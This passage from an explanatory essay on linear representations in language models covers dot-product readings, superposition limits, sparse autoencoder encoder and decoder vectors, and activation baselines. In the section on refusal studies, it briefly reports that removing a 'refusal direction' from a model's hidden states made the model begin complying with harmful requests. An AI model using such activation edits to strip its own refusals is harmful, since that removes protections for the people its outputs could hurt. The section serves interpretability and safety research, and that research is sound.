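Subtracting the second from the first shows that *p* must be positive, so a large enough Michael reading will activate the neuron on its own.

The lesson describes its directions as nearly perpendicular, and elsewhere suggests 85 to 95 degrees as a possible range. A dot product of 0.1 between **M** and **J** corresponds to about 84 degrees, just outside that range. The dot product of **M** + **J** with **M** is then 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, because **J** contributes 0.1. For Michael without Jordan, the neuron's activation is 0.1 instead of 0, so it adds a small amount of the basketball direction even when the text is about Michael Phelps. A bias of −1.1 would correct this, but in a real hidden state many concepts contribute in this way at once, and their contributions vary with the text.

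A hidden state of (**M** + **J**)/1.1 would also restore both readings to exactly 1. It would contain only 0.91 of each name vector, so even a reading of 1 would not mean that the model had added a full copy of **M**.

### A coordinate of 1 and a cosine of 1

The change of length exposes an ambiguity in the rule. A reader used to comparing vectors by cosine similarity may take 1 as the maximum, reached when two vectors match perfectly. For vectors of length 1, this is correct. If **u** and **v** both have length 1 and **u** · **v** = 1, the squared length of their difference is

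|**u** − **v**|² = **u** · **u** − 2(**u** · **v**) + **v** · **v** = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0

Only the zero vector has length 0, so **u** and **v** are identical. A hidden state of length 1 whose dot product with **M** is 1 is therefore equal to **M**, and contains nothing about Jordan, basketball or the rest of the sentence.

The lesson requires a vector that has a reading of 1 for both names, so it must be longer than that. Suppose more generally that **E** has a reading of 1 along each of *k* perpendicular directions **d**₁, …, **d**ₖ, all of length 1. Subtract all of them from **E** and call the remainder **R**:

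**R** = **E** − (**d**₁ + … + **d**ₖ)

The dot product of **R** with each direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so **R** is perpendicular to their sum, whose squared length is *k*. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

|**E**|² = *k* + |**R**|² ≥ *k*

and **E** has a length of at least √*k*. Its cosine similarity with any one of the directions is 1 divided by its length, and so at most 1/√*k*. For the two names alone this is 0.71. A hidden state that encodes 100 concepts by the lesson's rule has a length of at least 10 and a cosine of at most 0.1 with each of them.

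If **M** has length 1, a hidden state's dot product with **M** is its coordinate along **M**. A dot product of 1 fixes the component along **M** but not the components perpendicular to it. A cosine of 1 means that the hidden state points exactly along **M**, but it can have any positive length. For example, 5**M** and 0.01**M** both have a cosine of 1 with **M**, but their dot products with **M** are 5 and 0.01. The rule that a dot product of 1 means a concept is encoded only makes sense if the 1 is a coordinate. If it were a cosine, no vector could encode both "Michael" and "Jordan", because a vector can't point exactly along two different directions.

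### Why 1 suits yes-or-no concepts

As a coordinate, the 1 is a stipulation: Sanderson and Sun choose the scale so that the reading equals the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This makes the arithmetic of the AND gate easy to follow. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, turn the same convention into a definition with a margin of error. Let *f* be 1 for inputs that have the property and 0 for those that lack it. A hidden state **h** linearly represents the property with error ε if some readout vector **r** satisfies

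|**r** · **h** − *f*| < ε

for every input. The definition allows a constant as part of the readout, so nothing depends on the original numbers. If a readout gives 7 for every Michael and 3 for everyone else, subtracting 3 and dividing by 4 turns these into 1 and 0.

This conversion cannot make the readings consistent. For example, the Michael reading might range from 1 to 5 when the name is present and from 0 to 0.9 when it is absent. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups, but no change of scale will bring all the first group close to 1 and all the second close to 0. Hänni and colleagues use the term linear separability for the weaker property of being separable by a threshold.

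The difference affects the next layer. If both name readings stay within 0.1 of their proper values, the neuron's activation is between 0.8 and 1.2 for Michael Jordan and below 0.2 for either name alone. If the readings are only separable, a strong "Michael" can exceed a weak "Michael" and a weak "Jordan" combined, as 2**M** did. Hänni and colleagues prove that two properties can each be separable while no MLP of the kind they study makes their combination separable. A useful criterion would therefore be the ratio of the spread of readings within each group to the gap between the groups, which, unlike a dot product of 1, does not change with scale.

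Many concepts also come in degrees. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, uses the Michael Jordan example and compares each direction to a slider whose position shows how strongly a property is present. This works for sentiment, which can be mild or intense, but no position on the slider naturally corresponds to a dot product of 1. Beckmann presents the example as idealised because it omits layer normalisation and gives every concept its own neuron.

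### Athletes and sports in a real model

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind study that the lesson cites, investigated how a real language model stores such facts. It used Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the researchers kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

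Google DeepMind's findings partly match the lesson. Attention in the first two layers collects the athlete's names at the last name token. For two-token names, Google DeepMind could replace this whole stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last, with a modest loss of accuracy. This is close to **E** = **M** + **J**. The vectors for first and last names occupy different parts of the space, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname.

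The next five MLPs convert the sum into a hidden state from which a linear readout can recover the sport. A reduced model with only the summed names, these five MLPs and a readout still identified the correct sport in 86% of cases. The full model looked up the sport even when it received only the name, so the surrounding prompt hardly mattered.

For the readout, the team subtracted the average hidden state, computed a score for each of the three sports and took the highest. None of these steps used a value of 1. In a footnote, they predict that the projection of Michael Jordan's hidden state onto the "plays basketball" direction would be "unusually high", which compares it with other inputs, not with a fixed threshold.

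They had also expected that neurons might combine the names in a single step. Google DeepMind writes down the same AND gate as the lesson, then tests a version in which many neurons share the work for each athlete. Three results contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLPs reduced performance, so later MLPs rely on what earlier ones have computed.
- Different neurons mattered for different facts. The team examined nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. The effects on one fact had little correlation with the effects on another, except for the years of his NBA draft and an Olympics.
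- Most of the combining had happened before the signal reached the neurons that directly affected the answer.

The third result came from a measure that suits the lesson's neuron well: a neuron's value for the full name, minus its values for each name alone, plus its value for neither. For the lesson's neuron, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before the cut-off and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the combining of the names comes entirely from the cut-off. In Pythia, the median share due to the neuron's own cut-off was about 23%.

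Another problem arises when one neuron has to respond to several athletes. Suppose a basketball neuron reads summed name vectors and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The inputs for these two names have the same total as the inputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs use the same four name vectors. If the neuron's values before the cut-off are positive for the first pair, at least one value must be positive for the second pair, so the neuron will also respond to someone who may not play basketball. Earlier layers can prevent this by giving each full name a vector that is not just the sum of its parts. The team found that the MLPs partly do this, but could not establish that it explains the lookup.

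The team did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. For a randomly chosen pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. On Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links", so even this neuron does not represent baseball alone. The team concluded that they had not reached their main goal of explaining the lookup mechanistically, and Nanda later called the results "fairly negative".

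### What later work has added

One neuron per fact would also be wasteful. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) notes that models of this kind store fewer facts than an MLP of the same size could. It adds that an MLP needs some margin for error when it looks up a fact, because the inputs it gets from attention are imperfect. The lesson's bias of −1 leaves no margin for a person who shares only one of the names.

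Hänni and colleagues show how a network could, in principle, detect pairs of concepts without a separate neuron for each pair. With 1,000 concepts there are 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own AND gate would take 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the concepts and subtracts 1. The average of all the neurons whose subsets include both "Michael" and "Jordan" then indicates whether both are present. If only these two concepts are present, each of those neurons has an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If "Michael" occurs with an unrelated concept, only the few neurons whose subsets also include that concept activate, and the average stays low. The method works only when few concepts are present at once. It shows that the average can be 1 without any neuron dedicated to Michael Jordan, but not that real models work this way.

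The idea that single neurons can encode concepts has since regained some support. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity, using 200 well-known entities. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the best candidate neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the entities. Reversing the sign of the candidate's activation, and in some cases enlarging it, selectively impaired the model's recall of that entity in 131 of the 200 cases. When the candidate for Barack Obama was changed this way, the recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1.0.

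Activating an entity's neuron could also restore correct answers about that entity. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave "X" an average entity's hidden state and activated the original entity's neuron. A correct answer then appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63% of the questions it could answer with the real name, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, so the 63% may be an overestimate.

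These neurons resemble the lesson's more than anything Google DeepMind found in Pythia, since each gives access to several facts about one entity. But the effects were weaker in the other six models, and not every candidate in Qwen2.5-7B passed the test. Michael Jordan was not among the 48 people tested, though Michael Jackson was, and his candidate neuron passed. Troy and Helen of Troy had the same candidate neuron. Yona and colleagues found the candidates by comparing each neuron's activation with its own average and spread over 399 general prompts, so the threshold for high activation differed between neurons.

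## The vector that adds a concept and the vector that reads it

In the Michael Jordan example, attention adds the vector **M** to the hidden state when the first name is Michael, and the neuron later takes a dot product with **M** to detect the name. "The Michael direction" can therefore mean the vector that one layer adds or the vector that a later layer takes a dot product with. The same vector can be used for both because the example assumes that its directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Without those assumptions, adding a concept and detecting it generally require two different vectors.

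Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis along this line. What they call linear representation is the sum claim,

**h** = z₁**a**₁ + z₂**a**₂ + … + zₘ**a**ₘ

where **a**ᵢ is the feature vector of concept i and zᵢ its strength. What they call linear accessibility is the readability claim without the added constant, with **b**ᵢ as the readout vector of concept i.

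### When a reading equals the true value

Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the reading for concept i is

**b**ᵢ · **h** = z₁(**b**ᵢ · **a**₁) + z₂(**b**ᵢ · **a**₂) + … + zₘ(**b**ᵢ · **a**ₘ)

Suppose that only concept i is present, at strength 1. The reading is then **b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ, so this has to be 1. If only some other concept j is present, the reading is **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ, which has to be 0. Together these give the conditions for exact recovery:

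**b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ = 1, and **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ = 0 for every other j

They are also sufficient, because every term except zᵢ drops out of the sum. In this setting, a reading of exactly 1 means that the hidden state contains one full copy of the concept's feature vector, whatever else it contains.

Neither condition requires the feature vectors to be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". The feature vectors **a**_cat = (1, 0) and **a**_happy = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and are about 53 degrees apart. The readout vectors that meet the conditions are **b**_cat = (1, −0.75) and **b**_happy = (0, 1.25).

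| Concepts present | Hidden state | Dot product with **a**_cat | Dot product with **b**_cat | Dot product with **b**_happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "happy" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product with **a**_cat is 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it, because **a**_cat and **a**_happy are not perpendicular. Subtracting 0.6 copies of **a**_happy from **a**_cat leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to **a**_happy. Dividing this by 0.64 gives **b**_cat, whose dot product with **a**_cat is 1.

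The vector **b**_cat has length 1.25. Researchers often scale direction vectors to length 1, which here would change **b**_cat to (0.8, −0.6) and its reading from the correct value of 1 to 0.8. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. If every feature vector and readout vector had length 1, exact recovery would therefore require **b**ᵢ = **a**ᵢ for every concept, and the feature vectors would have to be perpendicular.

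A readout vector also depends on which other concepts the model stores. If the model stored "small", with feature vector (0.6, −0.8), instead of "happy", the feature vector for "cat" would stay the same, but its readout vector would have to become (1, 0.75).

### Probes, averages and removals

A linear probe is trained to read the concept correctly, which pushes its weights towards **b**_cat rather than **a**_cat. These weights are easy to misinterpret. For example, the second coordinate of **b**_cat is −0.75 because it cancels the effect of "happy" on the reading, even though the presence of a cat contributes nothing to that coordinate of the hidden state.

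Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode decisions from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) notes that a decoder often gives weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. The paper therefore multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recordings and divides by the variance of the decoded variable, which turns readout vectors into something closer to feature vectors.

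For an exact readout of a yes-or-no concept, this conversion gives the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. If "happy" is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference is **a**_cat. If 80% of cat texts are happy and 20% of the others are, the difference is **a**_cat + 0.6**a**_happy, or (1.36, 0.48). A difference of averages therefore estimates a concept's feature vector, but includes part of the vector for any other concept that tends to occur with it.

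Confusing the two vectors can also spoil an experiment that removes a concept. A common method takes the dot product of the hidden state with a vector of length 1, then subtracts that multiple of the vector. Using **a**_cat on the hidden state for "happy" alone subtracts 0.6**a**_cat and leaves (0, 0.8), even though the text doesn't mention a cat. The reading along **b**_cat is now −0.6. Reading with **b**_cat and subtracting that multiple of **a**_cat would have left the hidden state unchanged.

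Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find a double use of this kind in a well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of averages, which they added to hidden states at its full length in one intervention and scaled to length 1 and projected out in another. Both interventions worked, and both counted as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the vector's length matters when adding it but not when projecting it out, so the two experiments rest on different assumptions about what the vector is.

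They argue more generally that feature vectors and readout vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate of every hidden state doubles. The feature vector for "cat" then changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the readout vector has to change from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75) to keep the readings the same. No fixed rule can convert one kind of vector into the other under all such changes unless we also choose an inner product.

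### More concepts than dimensions

When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, it is impossible to recover all of them exactly. Suppose **a**₁ is a combination of other feature vectors, such as 2**a**₂ + 3**a**₃. If **b**₁ has a dot product of 0 with **a**₂ and **a**₃, its dot product with **a**₁ is also 0, when it should be 1. Recovering every concept exactly therefore requires that no feature vector is a combination of the others, and a space with d dimensions can hold at most d such vectors.

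A model can still represent more concepts than that if the readings can contain errors, which is the idea of superposition. These errors are called interference. Each other concept j that is present adds zⱼ(**b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ) to the reading for concept i. McCormick's *Reading and Writing with Projections* shows how large the errors can get by storing a loudspeaker's bass, volume and treble settings in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two directions have a dot product of −0.5. Settings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 are read back as 0.35, −0.1 and −0.25, because each reading is reduced by half the sum of the other two settings.

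The loudspeaker uses all three settings at once, but most concepts are absent from any given text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

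In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions further apart have a dot product of −0.81. A neuron with a bias of −0.31 and a cut-off at zero can therefore ignore any single concept other than its own. Its own concept produces 0.69 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of shrinkage as a side effect of suppressing interference. The neuron still makes mistakes when concepts coincide. It responds when both neighbours are present and its own concept is absent, and it does not respond when its own concept appears together with a distant one. Such coincidences are rare when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

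Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two concepts in a single dimension. One concept adds 1 to the hidden state and the other subtracts 1. If they rarely occur together, a positive number almost always indicates the first concept and a negative number the second, so two neurons with a cut-off recover both almost perfectly. A readout without a cut-off leaves at least half the variance of each concept unexplained.

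### A hundred concepts in 4,096 dimensions

Concepts interfere with each other much less in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions has a random feature vector of length 1 for each concept and uses the same vector to read it. The dot product of the vectors for two different concepts has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. McCormick drew one pair at random and got −0.017.

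With 100 concepts present at strength 1, the reading for an absent concept is the sum of 100 of these small dot products. Its standard deviation is

√100 × 1/√4096 ≈ 0.16

so most absent concepts have readings between −0.3 and 0.3. But a model that stores a million concepts has almost a million chances of a larger value. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, which here is a reading of about 0.76.

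Interference also makes the readings for the present concepts vary around 1. The lowest of the hundred is typically about 0.61, which is below the highest reading for an absent concept, so no single threshold separates the two groups. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly all the present concepts would be counted as present, but so would about 690 absent ones.

Under these assumptions, a reading of 1 is strong evidence that a concept is present, because an absent concept has less than one chance in ten billion of reaching it. With 400 concepts present instead of 100, however, the standard deviation doubles to 0.31, and about 690 absent concepts have readings above 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many concepts the hidden state contains, which one reading isn't enough to determine.

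Choosing the vectors more carefully than at random helps surprisingly little. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a known lower limit on interference. Let F be the number of concepts and d the number of dimensions, and scale every readout vector so that **b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ = 1. Averaged over all pairs of different concepts, the square of **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ is at least

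(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For three concepts in two dimensions, this limit is 0.25, so McCormick's dot products of −0.5 were as small in magnitude as possible. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is only 0.4% below the average for random vectors. The scaling matters because without it, shrinking the readout vectors would make all the interference look negligible, even though it would shrink the correct readings too.

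The same formula explains an error in the 3Blue1Brown lesson. Sanderson's video appeared to show 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions with every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart. Sanderson and Sun have since published a correction. The program had left a few pairs with dot products near 1 or −1. These were hard to see at the edges of the plot, and the cost function hardly penalised them. Sanderson now thinks such a packing is impossible, though the correction refers to 100,000 vectors rather than 10,000.

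It is also impossible for 10,000 vectors. By the formula, at least one pair must have a dot product of 0.0995 or more in size, which is almost 6 degrees away from perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, no more than 103 vectors can have every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart, and no more than 412 can have every pair between 85 and 95 degrees apart. A plot of pairwise angles can easily be misleading, though. If 100 copies of a vector lie along each of 100 perpendicular axes, 99% of pairs are exactly perpendicular and the other 1% are parallel.

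The lesson's broader point still holds, because the number of nearly perpendicular vectors does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The correction quotes a viewer, Nick Yoder, who estimates that the 89-degree limit only becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions. At 85 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion vectors.

### How many concepts a layer can hold

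Angles between pairs do not settle how many concepts a model can use, because interference from many concepts adds up. Let m be the number of stored concepts and k the number present at once. For random vectors, the highest reading among the absent concepts is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, and the standard deviation is √(k/d). Keeping that reading below a threshold of 0.5 requires about

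d = 8k ln m

dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) arrives at a condition of this form for large systems. With a million concepts and 100 present at once, it gives about 11,000 dimensions, which is more than the 4,096 in the example above but fewer than GPT-3 has.

This covers typical combinations of concepts. Garg and colleagues require the readings to stay within an error ε for every combination of up to k concepts, including the one with the worst interference. They make every dot product between different feature vectors smaller than ε/k, so that even k of them with the same sign cannot add up to more than ε. Random vectors achieve this with on the order of k² log m dimensions.

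Their proof implies that 4k² ln m / ε² dimensions are enough. For an error below 0.5, so that a threshold can separate present from absent concepts, this gives:

| Concepts stored | Present at once | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.2 million |

Storing a thousand times as many concepts takes only 1.5 times as many dimensions, but doubling the number present at once takes four times as many. The guarantee is useless in the last row, because a million dimensions would be enough to give every concept its own dimension.

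Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of vectors can do much better. Any linear readout with this guarantee needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, provided that k is small enough relative to m. To prove this, they arrange the numbers **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ in a table. If there are too few dimensions, a table with values near 1 on its diagonal must have large values off the diagonal, and so must the part of the table for any sufficiently large group of concepts. So for some concept, at least 2k others each interfere with its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so a text that contains those k concepts shifts the reading by more than ε.

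The limit of order k² comes from reading each concept with a single dot product, not from storing concepts as a sum. A non-linear readout can find, among all the combinations of feature vectors that add up to **h**, the one whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. Results from compressed sensing show that this recovers every combination of k concepts exactly with only about k log(m/k) dimensions. A model could therefore satisfy linear representation even if no linear probe reads its concepts reliably. Adding a bias and a cut-off after the dot product, as a neuron does, hardly changes the number of dimensions needed in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no concepts, where the readout only has to put the readings on the correct side of a threshold.

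These results show what is possible but don't establish what training produces. They also assume that the sum accounts for the whole hidden state, and nobody knows m or k for a real language model.

### Feature vectors that nearly coincide

The guarantee does not even require the feature vectors to be roughly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors **c**₁, …, **c**ₘ of length 1 and two further ones, **p** and **q**. They then add the same multiple of **p** to every feature vector and the same multiple of **q** to every readout vector. With a multiple of 3,

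**a**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + 3**p** and **b**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + 3**q**

If the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular, **b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ · **c**ᵢ = 1, and **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ = **c**ᵢ · **c**ⱼ = 0 when i ≠ j, so every reading is correct. Yet any two feature vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and each concept's feature vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own readout vector. Someone comparing these vectors by cosine would take all the concepts for near-synonyms and would hardly guess that a feature vector and its readout vector belong to the same concept.

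This depends on the length of the vectors, which is √10 here. Since **b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ = 1, the cosine between the two is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Garg and colleagues show that as the permitted lengths shrink towards 1 and the error towards 0, each readout vector has to align with its feature vector, and the vectors for different concepts have to become perpendicular. The simple picture of one direction per concept therefore requires a limit on the vectors' lengths as well as accurate readings.

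### Encoder and decoder vectors in sparse autoencoders

The feature vectors of a trained model are unknown, and researchers often estimate them with sparse autoencoders. For each feature i, the autoencoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with an encoder vector **w**ᵢ and adds a bias. It sets most of the results to zero, which gives the activations zᵢ. It then multiplies each decoder vector **d**ᵢ by zᵢ, and the sum of these products should rebuild the hidden state. The encoder vectors are thus readout vectors and the decoder vectors are feature vectors. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two is a feature's "true" direction, and answer that a feature has both.

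Among early designs, the autoencoder described in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* used the same vectors for the encoder and the decoder, while the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), let the two differ.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out what separate encoder vectors contribute. If the active features are known and none of their decoder vectors is a combination of the others, the best encoder vectors are the columns of

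W = D(DᵀD)⁻¹

where the columns of D are the decoder vectors of the active features. Multiplying out gives **w**ᵢ · **d**ᵢ = 1 and **w**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ = 0, the conditions for exact recovery. For "cat" and "happy" the formula returns (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25).

An autoencoder, though, uses the same encoder vector for a feature in every text. If "cat" sometimes occurs with "happy" and sometimes with "small", the ideal encoder vector is (1, −0.75) in the first case and (1, 0.75) in the second. No single vector is ideal for both, so training produces a compromise that suits the combinations in its data.

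If the encoder and decoder share their vectors, a bias can make up for part of the difference. Suppose half of all cat texts are also happy. The dot product with **a**_cat is then 1.6 for the happy ones and 1 for the rest. A bias of −0.3 changes these to 1.3 and 0.7, which average to the correct value of 1, but each is still off by 0.3.

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the encoder and decoder shared vectors of length 1 and had no bias, the vectors of features that were often active together tended to become perpendicular. With separate encoder vectors, the decoder vectors of such features kept a positive overlap, but the dot products **w**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ stayed close to zero. The autoencoder had learned encoder vectors that could read each feature with little interference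 from the features it overlapped with.

Overlap alone is a poor measure of interference, because two features that are never active together cannot interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams multiply the overlap of two decoder vectors by how often and how strongly both features are active together. By this measure, interaction between features fell from its peak during training, while the average squared overlap across all pairs increased.

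The encoder cannot eliminate interference when there are more features than dimensions. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices of feature vectors, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. With the best possible readout vectors, the average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random vectors. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model came within 0.7% of the minimum. This suggests that the excess comes from what the language model has learned, not from fitting an autoencoder.

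In practice the two vectors can differ considerably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares them in published autoencoders. For Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was about 0.8 in most layers, the same as for "cat" in the example, and about 0.55 in early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below both values.

Liu and Deng also looked for features tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word. In Llama's early layers, many encoder vectors had high dot products with the token embeddings of such a group, but almost no decoder vectors favoured a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layers, more than half of the decoder vectors favoured such a group, but almost no encoder vectors matched a group of input tokens. A label based on the decoder vector alone would miss what many early features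 detect.

To check the labels based on decoder vectors, Liu and Deng switched off individual features, which subtracts zᵢ**d**ᵢ from the hidden state. Depending on the layer, this typically changed the score of the feature's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with about 0.1 or less for other features with decoder vectors of similar length. The experiment confirms what these features add to the hidden state when active. As Liu and Deng point out, it cannot test whether the encoder vector detects the right inputs, because switching a feature off removes only what the decoder added.

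## Where the zero and the unit of a reading come from

The conditions for exact recovery assume that a hidden state is only a sum of feature vectors. A text with none of the concepts would then have the zero vector as its hidden state, and every reading would be 0. In real models, the hidden states of all texts share a large component, so a reading needs a baseline to set its zero. It also needs a unit, because hidden states differ greatly in length between layers and between models.

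### The average hidden state is far from zero

If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured this average in Phi-2, a language model with 32 layers and 2,560 dimensions. Its length was 8.7 at layer 2 and 51.1 at layer 28, and between these layers it stayed at 33% to 44% of a typical hidden state's length.

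This builds up in the residual stream because nearly every attention and MLP part adds a small constant vector in roughly the same direction. Hardly any of it comes from the token embeddings, whose average has a length of only 0.42. A few coordinates with extreme values can also contribute. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these "massive activations" occupy the same coordinates almost regardless of the input.

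The average hidden state, the part common to all texts, shifts every reading. The dot product of a vector with a random direction of length 1 has a typical size of about the vector's length divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. At layer 28 of Phi-2, the average hidden state has length 51.1, so this size is 51.1/√2560, or about 1. A reading of 1 or −1 in that layer may therefore come entirely from this average.

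The remedy is to subtract a baseline **h**₀. Svozil defines the reading along a direction **u** of length 1 as

**u** · (**h** − **h**₀) = **u** · **h** − **u** · **h**₀

Since **u** · **h**₀ is the same number for every input, a linear probe with an added constant already has a baseline built in.

### The baseline determines what counts as absent

Suppose a "Michael" direction of length 1 has an average dot product of 9 with hidden states for "Michael", 5 with those for other first names and 2 with those from texts without names. The average over all text is 3. Here are the average readings of the three groups with four possible baselines:

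| Group | Zero vector | Average of all text | Average of other first names | Halfway between "Michael" and other first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael" | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other first names | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| No name | 2 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

In the 3Blue1Brown lesson, a dot product of zero or less means the concept is absent. By that rule, "Michael" would count as present even in texts without names if the baseline were the zero vector. If the baseline were the average of all text, it would count as present for "Tim", perhaps because the direction partly responds to first names in general. The third baseline puts the average "Tim" at 0, but individual hidden states for "Tim" still fall on both sides of it. The halfway point is the most useful baseline for a yes-or-no decision, though a reading of 0 then marks the borderline between the two groups rather than the absence of the name.

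Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the zero vector is a poor stand-in for "absent". Typical hidden states are far from it, and most behaviours are present to some degree in typical text. They studied refusal, and took the average hidden state for harmless prompts as the baseline **h**₀. With **r** for the average over harmful prompts minus **h**₀, their reading is

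α = **r** · (**h** − **h**₀) / |**r**|²

which is 0 at the average for harmless prompts and 1 at the average for harmful ones.

They also found that the choice of zero matters a great deal in one model, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Projecting **r** out of the hidden states, as Arditi and colleagues did, sets the reading to 0 measured from the zero vector. In this model, it produced strings of random characters. Setting α to 0 relative to **h**₀ produced coherent text that began to comply with a harmful request. The simpler projection method had worked on several transformers, so an incorrect zero does not always do this much damage.

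A baseline also depends on the texts used to compute it. In Phi-2, the average hidden state for one sample of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the average for another, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for computer code. A baseline computed from prose therefore leaves a constant error in readings of code.

Neurons have a baseline of their own. If **w** is a neuron's row and b its bias, its value before the cut-off is

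**w** · **h** + b = **w** · (**h** − **h**₀) + (**w** · **h**₀ + b)

where **h** is now the normalised hidden state that the MLP receives and **h**₀ the average of such states. The last bracket is the neuron's value at the average hidden state. In Phi-2 its median was between about −1.6 and −1.2, so a typical neuron becomes active only when the hidden state's departure from the average contributes more than that. In the middle layers, **w** · **h**₀ was about 50 times as large as the bias. Tuomi also removed the common component from the hidden states at layer 10, which increased the share of strongly active neurons about ninefold, while removing an equal amount along a random direction had little effect. A researcher can safely subtract the baseline from a reading, but subtracting it inside the model changes what the model computes.

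### Why a reading of 1 can be at chance level

The layer normalisation that the toy model left out has two common forms. Older models mostly use LayerNorm, which Ba and colleagues introduced in 2016, and many recent ones use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in 2019. Coordinate i of the result is

LayerNorm: gᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

RMSNorm: gᵢhᵢ/√(|**h**|²/d + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates of **h**, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the gain gᵢ and bias bᵢ are learned. For the toy hidden state (2, 1, 2), without gain, bias or ε, LayerNorm gives (0.71, −1.41, 0.71) and RMSNorm gives (1.15, 0.58, 1.15).

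LayerNorm subtracts μ, the average of a single hidden state's coordinates. This is different from subtracting a baseline, which is an average over many hidden states. LayerNorm can therefore keep most of the part common to those states, as it does in Phi-2.

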